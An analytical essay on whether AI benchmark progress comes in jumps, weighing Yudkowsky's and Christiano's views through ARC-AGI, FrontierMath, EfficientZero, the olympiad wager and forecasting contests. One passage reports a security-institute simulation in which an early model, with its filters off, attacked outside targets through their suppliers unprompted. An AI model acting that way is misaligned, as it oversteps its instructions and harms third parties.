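A system can also raise its score by using more compute on each question, for instance by reasoning for longer or choosing among many attempts. This produced one of the best-known leaps on ARC-AGI-1. *ARC Prize 2024* (2024) reports that the 2024 prize contest had raised the record from 33 to 55.5 per cent. Shortly afterwards, a preview of OpenAI's o3 model reached 75 per cent at $200 a task and 88 per cent at more than $1,000 a task, according to a forum post, *Addendum to ARC-AGI analysis (18 Nov ’25)* (2025).

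The last two figures come from the same model, so the difference between them shows the effect of spending alone. Spending at least five times as much halved the errors. But *ARC-AGI-3* notes that language models without training in step-by-step reasoning still did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 in March 2026, so OpenAI needed the new method as well as the budget to make the whole leap.

Eleven months after the o3 preview, Google's Gemini 3 Pro also scored 75 per cent, at 49 cents a task. The cost had fallen about 400-fold. Better methods, cheaper hardware, lower prices and training on similar puzzles may all have contributed, but nobody has published a breakdown. The comparison gives a rough idea of how much OpenAI's spending distorted the record. With a budget of a dollar a task, a score of 75 per cent would have come nearly a year later, and researchers could have watched cheaper systems approach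 it.

The prize contests hold spending down, and their results look much less dramatic. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 1,455 teams submitted 15,154 entries on ARC-AGI-2 and that the best reached 24 per cent, at 20 cents a task. In the same month, ARC Prize listed a commercial model, Claude Opus 4.5, at 37.6 per cent for $2.20 a task. According to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), the top entries proposed a solution, checked it, and kept revising it until it stopped improving. A loop like this can score higher because the method is better or because more money was spent running it, and we can't tell which without knowing the cost.

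These contests are also evidence about whether a large group of researchers can overlook an available gain. The first, in 2020, drew 913 teams, and the winner solved about 20 per cent of the tasks. According to *ARC Prize 2024*, simple brute-force search could have reached 49 per cent in 2020, yet the record was only 33 per cent when the 2024 contest began. Prize money had grown from $20,000 to $1.1 million by then. Yudkowsky could argue that hundreds of teams left an available gain unused for four years. Christiano could answer that a $20,000 prize hardly shows that people cared about the field, and that the record rose once the prize money increased.

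### Training for the test and faulty tasks

Developers can also raise a score by training on material that resembles the test, even if nobody has leaked the hidden tasks. A computer can easily check answers to ARC-AGI tasks, so a developer can have a model invent similar puzzles and solve them, discard the wrong answers, train on the rest, and repeat this millions of times.

*ARC-AGI-3* argues that this happened with the first two versions, whether or not anyone intended it. Its evidence is a reasoning trace in which Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think translated the numbers in a grid into colours using ARC-AGI's colour code, although the prompt mentioned neither the code nor the benchmark. The trace shows that the model had been trained on a lot of ARC-AGI material, but not how many points that training added to its score.

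The 84.6 per cent on ARC-AGI-2 is ambiguous for the same reason. D-Machine, a commenter in an online discussion of that score, noted that it came from the semi-private tasks, not the fully private ones. Companies never receive the semi-private tasks as a file, but their models have to read them during the test, which leaves a small risk of leaks. Training on similar tasks is a more serious worry, and keeping the test tasks secret doesn't prevent it.

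The best way to measure the effect is to write new tasks after the model has finished training. OpenAI did this for Astra in computer security. Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, in which a model has to turn known software flaws into working attacks, compared with 78.5 per cent for Sol. OpenAI was concerned that the models might have seen the older flaws in training, so it built a second version using flaws from the previous three months. According to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, Astra scored 39 per cent on that version. Some of the 61-point difference may come from the newer flaws being harder, so the difference is an upper limit on what familiarity contributed. It would help to know how far Sol's score fell on the same new tasks.

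Mistakes in a benchmark can also hold scores down, because a system that solves a problem correctly gets no credit if the answer key is wrong. In June 2026 Epoch AI published a corrected version of FrontierMath, its set of very difficult mathematics problems, which addressed errors in 42 per cent of the problems. If 30 keys in 100 are wrong, a system that can solve 80 per cent of the problems will score 56 per cent, and correcting the keys will immediately raise its score by 24 points.

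The best score on the hardest group of FrontierMath problems was about 5 per cent in July 2025, and Astra scored 97.6 per cent on the corrected set in September 2026. The correction can explain only part of this rise. Even if errors had made 42 per cent of those problems impossible to get right, a perfect system would have scored 58 per cent on the original set. The 2025 systems scored far below that, so most of the rise had other causes. Epoch AI would have to run the 2025 models on the corrected problems to measure how much the correction contributed.

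### How lumpy the algorithmic part is

Researchers have tried to separate the effect of better algorithms from that of more computing power by fitting a formula to many past results. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, did this for 124 image-recognition models tested on ImageNet. Their formula predicts a model's accuracy from its computing power, amount of training data and year of publication. If two models used the same computing power and data but the later one is more accurate, Erdil and Besiroglu attribute the difference to algorithms.

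They estimate that better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given accuracy every nine months, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 4 to 25 months. To estimate how much algorithms, computing power and data each contributed to a particular improvement, they calculated the effect of changing them one at a time and averaged the results over every possible order. Algorithms accounted for between 25 and 70 per cent of the improvement, depending on which two models they compared. The share was highest for the years just after AlexNet and lower later, when laboratories were scaling up.

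None of this shows whether the progress was lumpy, because Erdil and Besiroglu's formula assumes a constant pace. They made that assumption because they had too few models to estimate each year separately, and they warn readers not to conclude that the pace really was constant. One enormous discovery or fifty small ones could produce the same nine-month figure. The figure also depends on the target accuracy. They calculate a halving time of about eight months for 60 per cent and about three weeks for 88 per cent, because older methods could hardly have reached 88 per cent with any amount of computing power.

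In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Anson Ho and colleagues applied a similar method to more than 200 results on text prediction from 2012 to 2023. They found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, with an interval of 5 to 14. Their model assumed steady progress, but they estimated the Transformer's contribution separately and concluded that it cut the compute needed by a factor of between 3 and 46. At one halving every eight months, that equals between one and four years of progress, or roughly 11 to 38 per cent of the decade's total on a logarithmic scale. The lower figure is close to Christiano's guess of 10 per cent for all big jumps combined. The upper figure is well above the 30 per cent that he thought implausible for newcomers, although the Transformer came from Google, which was not a newcomer.

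The Transformer has a still larger role in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, where Hans Gundlach and colleagues credit it with most of the saving they could reconstruct. The two fitted formulas treat its saving as a fixed number, but in these experiments it grew with the training budget. Between the two budgets mentioned earlier, every tenfold increase in computing power multiplied the saving by about 2.6. If laboratories use four times as much computing power each year, a saving that grows at this rate will rise by nearly 80 per cent a year without any new idea. (They measured it over a narrow range, and the rate may not hold for the largest models.)

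This is good evidence for Yudkowsky's view of ideas and also for Christiano's view of records, because one idea seems to have mattered more than all the others combined, yet it produced no great leap when it appeared. Anyone who watched the scores would have missed the biggest algorithmic advance of the decade. They would also have seen a jump when Sol's score tripled, even though no research had taken place.

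Reasoning models may be a second such case. Epoch AI finds that since September 2024, when the first of them appeared, the best models have gained 14 points a year on its index, compared with 6 for models without reasoning training. After two years, the frontier would be 16 points higher than under the older method, a gap that would take the older method more than two and a half years to cover. Yet the index had no large jump. One of the larger early gains, from o1-mini to o1, was six points in three months, or about five months of progress at the new pace.

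The idea also had weak early versions. *ARC-AGI-3* traces it to chain-of-thought prompting in 2022, when researchers got a model to write out its steps before answering. OpenAI turned this into a training method and released the first product more than two years later. Christiano expects roughly this pattern, in which a mediocre version is public for years before the good one. But it isn't certain that reasoning models caused the faster pace. In another analysis, Epoch AI dates the change from about 8 to about 15 points a year to April 2024, five months before the first reasoning model came out, and says the data from before 2023 are very uncertain.

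### What an average can hide

A defender of Yudkowsky could object that a broad index is bound to look smooth even when one ability jumps. If the Epoch index were a simple average of its 37 benchmarks, and two of them concerned computer security, three years of security progress in one year would raise the index by 15.5 points instead of 14, assuming normal progress elsewhere. Nobody would notice the extra 1.5 points, because Epoch AI's 90 per cent intervals for single models are three to five points wide.

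This seems most likely to have happened in security. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests leading models, reported results above the earlier trend on its cyber tasks. In September the institute described a simulation in which an early version of Astra, with its security filters switched off, attacked outside targets through their software suppliers without being asked to. It completed the attack in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for Sol.

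The objection is sound. Christiano's claim is about domains that people care about, and computer security is one of them, so he can't answer by pointing to the average across all domains. The usual complaint about picking an example after the event is also weaker here, since the institute was already tracking these tasks because of the danger before the scores rose.

But the cyber results look more like faster progress than a leap. The institute compared a series of models with a trend, and none is known to have been years ahead of it. The simulated attack measures how a model tends to act as well as what it can do, so a more reckless model would score higher without being more skilled. On ExploitGym, another test of turning flaws into attacks, Astra succeeded 42.4 per cent of the time and Sol 30.3 per cent, a gain of about half a unit on the S-shaped curve. Astra's gain over Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3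 was three times as large.

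## Predictions and disputes in which the two views were tested

On 3 November 2021 Yudkowsky posted a link to the EfficientZero paper and wrote that the result, if true, was "straight-up falsifying" Christiano's view of present-day AI. The two argued about it for the next two days, returned to it at the end of the month, and ended up agreeing about most of it. They also publicly bet on a mathematics contest. Larger groups have since forecast AI benchmark scores, which gives a few more tests of their views.

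### What EfficientZero did

The benchmark, Atari 100k, gives a program 100,000 moves in each of 26 games, or about two hours of play. (Yudkowsky wrote 100,000 frames, but each move lasts four frames, so the program sees 400,000.) A score of 0 per cent means the program plays no better than at random, and 100 per cent means it matches a person who has practised for two hours:

score = (program − random) / (human − random)

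*Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2021) started from MuZero, a DeepMind program that learns a model of a game and plans with it. MuZero turns each screen into an internal state, a long list of numbers. It predicts how that state would change after each possible move, what reward would follow, and how good the new position would be. Before moving, it searches a tree of possible futures, mostly along the promising branches. It then learns to prefer the moves the search favoured.

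MuZero does badly with little data, because rewards and values give its model only a few numbers to learn from at each step. EfficientZero has three changes:

- It compares the state it predicted with the state it computes from the real next screen, which gives it hundreds of numbers to learn from.
- It predicts the total reward over the next few moves, not the reward at each one. In Pong, anyone can see that a motionless player will miss the ball, but it is hard to say in exactly which frame the point will be lost.
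- When it learns from old games, which a weaker version of itself played, it uses fewer of the recorded rewards and searches again with its current model to estimate the rest.

Ye and colleagues also tested versions with one change removed.

| Program | Mean score | Median score |
|---|---|---|
| MuZero | 56% | 23% |
| SPR, the previous record holder | 70% | 42% |
| EfficientZero without state matching | 88% | 34% |
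| EfficientZero without total-reward prediction | 148% | 55% |
| EfficientZero without the correction for old games | 147% | 84% |
| EfficientZero | 194% | 109% |

EfficientZero's mean was about 2.8 times SPR's and its median about 2.6 times. People in the dispute used 2.7 and 2.8, based on slightly different scores that still appear in the paper's text. Rohin Shah, a DeepMind researcher, first misread "170% better" as 1.7 times instead of 2.7 times. He thought the correct figure was a bigger deal, but still not crazy.

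Removing any one idea from the system left between 45 and 76 per cent of the mean score, and even the weakest of these reduced versions had a higher mean than SPR, though a lower median. Christiano would expect this, whereas Yudkowsky argues that a nearly complete system may be nearly useless, but the result comes from only one system.

The mean also makes the advance look broader than it was. EfficientZero reached about 14 times the human level in Breakout and 7 times in Demon Attack, and these two games account for 64 per cent of its gain over SPR in mean score. SPR did better in nine of the 26 games. Christiano counted about eight games in which the gain was both large and faster than the earlier trend. He guessed that the researchers had thought hardest about a few games that strongly affect the averages, but he didn't think this made the progress small.

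### Fourfold, twofold, fourfold

The participants wanted to know how much more play the older programs would have needed to match EfficientZero, but nobody had measured this. When Yudkowsky asked, the paper's first author replied that the necessary runs would take too much time and computing power.

Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, used a graph to estimate how much more play MuZero would have needed to match EfficientZero. After the same amount of play, MuZero had reached about half the human level and EfficientZero about 1.9 times that level. If scores rise in proportion to play, MuZero would have needed 3.8 times as much. That assumption is weak, because learning curves usually flatten, and MuZero might have needed far more play or never caught up. But the estimate also used MuZero as the baseline when SPR held the record, and the same method applied to SPR gives a factor of only 2.8.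 Christiano suspected that the true saving was more than fourfold.

He then compared it with earlier progress. He guessed that MuZero was twice as efficient as the best algorithm of the year before, which was perhaps four times as efficient as the one before that. The yearly gains would then be fourfold, twofold and fourfold. The first two average 2.8-fold a year, and we can use that rate to calculate how many years of past progress a third gain of a given size would equal.

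| Saving in 2021 | Years of earlier progress | How early |
|---|---|---|
| 4-fold | 1.3 | 4 months |
| 10-fold | 2.2 | 1.2 years |
| 100-fold | 4.4 | 3.4 years |

These figures depend on a two-year trend based on guesses. Christiano also pointed out that if other programs were better than MuZero, the twofold gain was larger than estimated and the last fourfold gain smaller.

Karnofsky was puzzled that the argument had continued after Gwern's estimate. He had assumed that Yudkowsky meant a gain of at least tenfold, and he thought they should have settled whether the sequence was 4-2-4 or something like 4-2-100. Yudkowsky admitted that he had at first assumed the gain was between tenfold and a hundredfold. He agreed that a fourfold gain over two years was "standard software improvement speed" and that it didn't challenge Christiano's view at all.

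### How hard DeepMind had tried

Yudkowsky had also assumed that DeepMind had put substantial effort into the problem. Christiano doubted this, because a much smaller academic group had produced SPR and MuZero hadn't set a record on this task when it came out. If DeepMind had tried at least as hard as the new team and failed, Christiano would have given another project of that size a 10 to 20 per cent chance of making big progress, but he found the result much less surprising if DeepMind hadn't tried. MuZero's tree search was difficult to reproduce, and he thought an academic asked beforehand would have expected a large gain from combining it with SPR's better predictions.

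Richard Ngo, another participant, expected the objection that DeepMind considers both efficient learning and games important steps towards general AI. If even DeepMind neglected the problem, the objection goes, that counts against the idea that people working directly on general AI will make its progress smooth. Christiano replied that learning Atari in two hours is mostly about learning to see, and that he thought it quite plausible, perhaps 50 per cent, that DeepMind found the benchmark uninteresting too. His answer is reasonable for Atari, but it means that a rich, competent laboratory interested in the general problem can still fail to pursue a fairly obvious improvement for years, which is much of what Yudkowsky claims.

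The gain does seem to have been obvious. Beth Barnes, a researcher who took part in the discussion, said that people had been talking about matching predicted states to real ones since about 2018. A friend of hers at DeepMind told her that the company had tried the idea before it was focusing on data efficiency, but it hadn't helped then. The company apparently ignored it for a while afterward.

Within days of the EfficientZero paper, DeepMind published a paper on similar additions to MuZero, tested on harder games than Atari. In those games, adding SPR's method of prediction to MuZero roughly doubled its efficiency, and Christiano thought DeepMind's own algorithm was probably even better. The outside team behind EfficientZero was therefore not far ahead of DeepMind, although the jump in the benchmark record was just as large.

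On 26 November Christiano listed three outcomes that he thought favoured his view. The gain had turned out to be closer to the earlier trend than Yudkowsky first believed, DeepMind had similar results, and DeepMind hadn't cared much about the benchmark. Christiano said that if only one of these had happened, he would have moved towards Yudkowsky's view. Yudkowsky broadly agreed and told him, "you win a Bayes point". He partly blamed himself for rushing to share exciting news without allowing for how authors present their results.

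The size of the gain is the best evidence of the three. DeepMind's lack of interest is weaker evidence, because Yudkowsky also expects important ideas to go neglected. Neither man wrote down probabilities for the three outcomes beforehand, so nobody can say how strongly the outcomes favor either view.

### Atari after 2021

AlexNet and AlphaGo began periods of faster progress, but EfficientZero didn't. One reader of the EfficientZero paper had predicted that other work would soon beat it by at least 25 per cent. More than a year later, he noted that it still held the record.

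*EfficientZero V2* (2024) eventually took the record, and three of its five authors had worked on the original. *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* (2025) still named it as the record holder. *DyMoDreamer* (2025) compares six other programs from 2023 to 2025, including its own. Their mean scores run from 125 to 157 per cent and their medians from 37 to 71, all below EfficientZero's 2021 scores. Unlike EfficientZero, most of these programs practise inside their own predictions and don't search a tree before each move.

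Progress continued on some games where EfficientZero was weak. In *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* (2026), a newer program averages 1,205 points in Alien and 292 in Amidar, compared with EfficientZero's 809 and 149. A human scores about 7,100 and 1,700.

A different method did overtake EfficientZero's mean within two years. Schwarzer and colleagues' *Bigger, Better, Faster* (2023) described BBF, which reached a mean of about 225 per cent without tree search. That was only about a sixth more than EfficientZero's 194, whereas EfficientZero had nearly tripled the previous record. The slower progress afterwards fits Christiano's description of the benchmark as one that few people cared about. Many researchers had moved on to programs that handle several kinds of task with the same settings, so they weren't trying only to raise this score.

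### The olympiad wager

In November 2021 Christiano and Yudkowsky disagreed about how soon an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for school pupils. Christiano's *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022) states their predictions for the contests from 2022 to 2025.

| Event in at least one of the four years | Christiano | Yudkowsky |
|---|---|---|
| An AI built before the contest wins gold | 8% | 16% |
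| Such an AI solves the hardest problem | 4% | no figure |

Yudkowsky had put the probability at 16 per cent or more. Christiano invited him to name a higher figure and, when he didn't, treated the forecast as exactly 16 per cent. The AI had to follow the time limits and other conditions of the IMO Grand Challenge, an existing public contest for AI systems. But Yudkowsky rejected the requirement that developers release their software beforehand, because he was predicting what AI would be able to do.

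"Hardest problem" normally meant problem 6. It meant problem 3 if problem 6 was geometry, or if problem 3 was combinatorics and problem 6 was algebra. Christiano wanted to exclude problems that are hard for people but that a computer can solve by brute force.

He warned that the wager was weak evidence about crowded fields, because automatic theorem proving had received little investment and had almost no trend to extrapolate. He was also testing an intuition about a field he had never worked in. The two had looked for a disagreement closer to their main dispute but had not found one.

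He still promised that if an AI won gold, he would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25 to perhaps 40 per cent, and his probability of a hard takeoff (a very abrupt transition to powerful AI) from 30 to about 50 per cent. Since he gave gold an 8 per cent chance overall, the second change implies that he gave it a 13 per cent chance in a world heading for a hard takeoff and a 6 per cent chance otherwise. By the same arithmetic, four years without gold should have lowered his probability of a hard takeoff only from 30 to 28 per cent.

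Shortly before the 2025 results, the prediction market page on the wager, *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, listed more detailed terms, apparently in Christiano's own words. A credible public announcement would be enough. The AI could write its proofs in ordinary language and choose among many drafts, but it had to submit one final proof for each problem, and partly correct answers wouldn't count.

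### Silver, then gold

In July 2024 Google DeepMind's AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 together solved four of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 28 points, one short of gold. People first translated the problems into a formal language. The systems needed up to three days for some problems, while contestants get two sessions of four and a half hours.

OpenAI announced a gold-level score on the International Math Olympiad on 19 July 2025. Willison (2025), in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, quotes OpenAI researcher Alexander Wei, who said the model worked within the two normal sessions, without tools or the internet, and wrote its proofs in ordinary language. It solved five problems. Google DeepMind announced the same score two days later. The prediction market resolved to yes, and Christiano confirmed the result.

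Christiano's other prediction, about the hardest problems, held up. In 2024 the hardest problem under his rule was problem 3, because it was combinatorics and problem 6 was algebra. No AI solved problem 3, though AlphaProof solved problem 6, which only five human contestants had managed. In 2025 the hardest problem under his rule was problem 6, and both companies' models failed on it. He had said he was more confident about the hardest problems than about gold, because an AI could win gold in a year when the other problems happened to suit it. Yudkowsky gave no figure for this prediction, so the result can't show which of them forecast better.

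By 2025, gold was no great surprise to anyone who had followed the results. After the silver result, the market put the probability of gold at about 69 per cent, and the record then rose from four problems to five in a year. Someone still relying on a 2022 forecast would have been very surprised. Measured by medals, this looks like steady progress that was faster than most people had expected.

Progress looks more abrupt if we follow only general-purpose language models. According to Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities*, the best of these models could solve two of the six problems on the 2025 United States olympiad, a similar contest. Within months, OpenAI's model solved five of six on the international olympiad. OpenAI hadn't released that model, so part of the suddenness came from secrecy, as Christiano expects of large private projects.

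Theorem proving was a small field when the two men made their forecasts, but by 2025 some of the world's richest laboratories were competing for the medal. Christiano's view allows rapid progress when investment in a neglected field rises sharply. The wager therefore mainly tested how soon machines would become good at mathematics, and people can disagree about that even if they agree about jumps.

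The wager is weak evidence about whose judgement is better. Yudkowsky gave an AI winning gold twice the probability that Christiano did, so the result favours him by 2 to 1. A reader who began with equal confidence in both should now be two-thirds confident in Yudkowsky, if the wager is a fair test of their views. Christiano originally wrote that people should double Yudkowsky's weight relative to his own if that happened. One commenter called that far too strong and suggested a factor of about 1.05, because neither man had spent much time on the question. Christiano agreed that such a small change would be reasonable and moved his advice to a footnote.

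### Forecasts by larger groups

Other forecasters shared Christiano's scepticism about gold. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, AI experts gave gold by 2025 an average probability of 8.6 per cent. Superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting on other questions, gave it 2.3 per cent. Few of them can have relied on Christiano's argument about crowded fields, so his low figure is poor evidence that the argument misled him.

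In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, organised a contest in which he paid professional forecasters to predict the best scores on several benchmarks, including MATH, a set of problems from school mathematics competitions. The record on MATH at the time was 6.9 per cent. The forecasters' median prediction for the end of June 2022 was 12.7 per cent, and the actual score was 50.3 per cent.

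In April 2022 Google's language model PaLM scored 8.8 per cent, so the forecast still looked optimistic. The public record jumped by more than 41 points at the very end of June, when Google announced Minerva, a version of PaLM with extra training on scientific papers and mathematical web pages. On the S-shaped scale, the forecasters had expected a gain of about 0.7 units over the period, and the actual gain was 2.6. They had expected a score of around 50 per cent in 2025, so Minerva reached that level about three years earlier than they had forecast.

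But few teams had worked on MATH, which was little more than a year old, and most of Minerva's improvement came from additional training data, not a new algorithm. Taking the most common answer from many attempts, which uses more computing power, raised the score from 33.6 to 50.3 per cent. As in Go, a rich laboratory had made a serious attempt on a benchmark where others had done little. Christiano's view allows for that, although a forecaster who followed the trend on MATH would have been badly wrong.

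The results on Steinhardt's other questions were less surprising. On MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects, the forecasters predicted 57.1 per cent and the result was 67.5. Many more laboratories were reporting scores on MMLU than on MATH, and the error was smaller, at about 0.4 units compared with 1.9. Progress was slower than predicted on a test of whether image-recognition programs can withstand deliberate attempts to fool them.

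In 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute concluded that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is still substantially underestimating the pace of AI. The median expert forecast for LiveCodeBench Pro Hard, a set of very difficult programming problems, was 14 per cent, and the best system reached 33 per cent.

This field is far more crowded than MATH was in 2021. Every leading laboratory sells AI for programming, and programming contests are a standard way to demonstrate its skill. But we can't tell from a forecast and a final score whether the experts missed a jump. The score might have risen in fairly equal steps over several models, or one model might have produced most of the gain. The best models solved none of the hard problems when the benchmark appeared in 2025, and that low starting point makes large increases more likely either way. Since broad measures of AI ability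 have risen steadily, I would guess the experts mainly misjudged the speed of progress.

### Counting the quiet years

Forecasters can combine results by adding bits, where one bit is a doubling of the odds. Yudkowsky gained one bit from the olympiad gold. If no AI had won, Christiano would have gained log₂(0.92/0.84), or about an eighth of a bit. It would take between seven and eight results like that to offset one gold medal.

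Suppose the two men gave the same probabilities, 8 and 16 per cent, to a hundred independent events.

| Events that happen | Leader | Odds in the leader's favour |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | Christiano, by 4.1 bits | 17 to 1 |
| 12 | Yudkowsky, by 0.5 bits | 1.4 to 1 |
| 16 | Yudkowsky, by 5.0 bits | 31 to 1 |

The break-even point is between 11 and 12 events. Yudkowsky can therefore be the better forecaster even if the event doesn't happen in 84 cases out of a hundred. Collecting enough evidence for odds of 20 to 1 would usually take around a hundred such questions.

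Yudkowsky accepted this way of keeping score. He said that if progress is jerky, Christiano will win a little in most weeks and Yudkowsky will win back more once every year or two. Plausible probabilities give a similar interval. If Yudkowsky gives a jump a 2 per cent chance each week and Christiano gives it 1 per cent, Yudkowsky loses about a seventieth of a bit in each quiet week and breaks even if a jump comes about every 69 weeks.

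The hundred questions have to be independent, which is hard to arrange in machine learning. If one new model raised thirty scores and we counted thirty successes, Yudkowsky would gain thirty bits from one event. It would be fairer to group results by the advance that caused them, or to ask about one benchmark from each area.

Both sides also have to give probabilities, including on questions where they expect little to happen. In November 2021 Christiano gave Tesla a one-in-three chance of having full self-driving in 2024. Tesla's cars still needed a driver's supervision that year, but Yudkowsky had offered no probability of his own, so we can't use the result to judge which of them forecast better.

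Economic statistics won't quickly show which view is right either. Yudkowsky and Christiano discussed world output in September 2021, and Yudkowsky said he expected it to stay on trend until the world ended abruptly. Years of ordinary growth would fit his view as well as Christiano's, so questions meant to test the two views need to be about what AI systems can do.

Finally, the scoring has to separate speed from jumps. If both men expect a benchmark to rise by 10 points in a year and it rises by 40 in eight equal steps, both misjudged the speed, but there was no jump. Forecasters could give one distribution for the year's total gain and another for the largest single step's share of it. They would also have to record beforehand how many people were working on the task and how much they were spending, because Christiano's claim implies that the largest step's share will be smaller where those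 figures are higher. A year of results from fifty benchmarks would begin to test that, even if everyone's forecasts of the totals were wrong.
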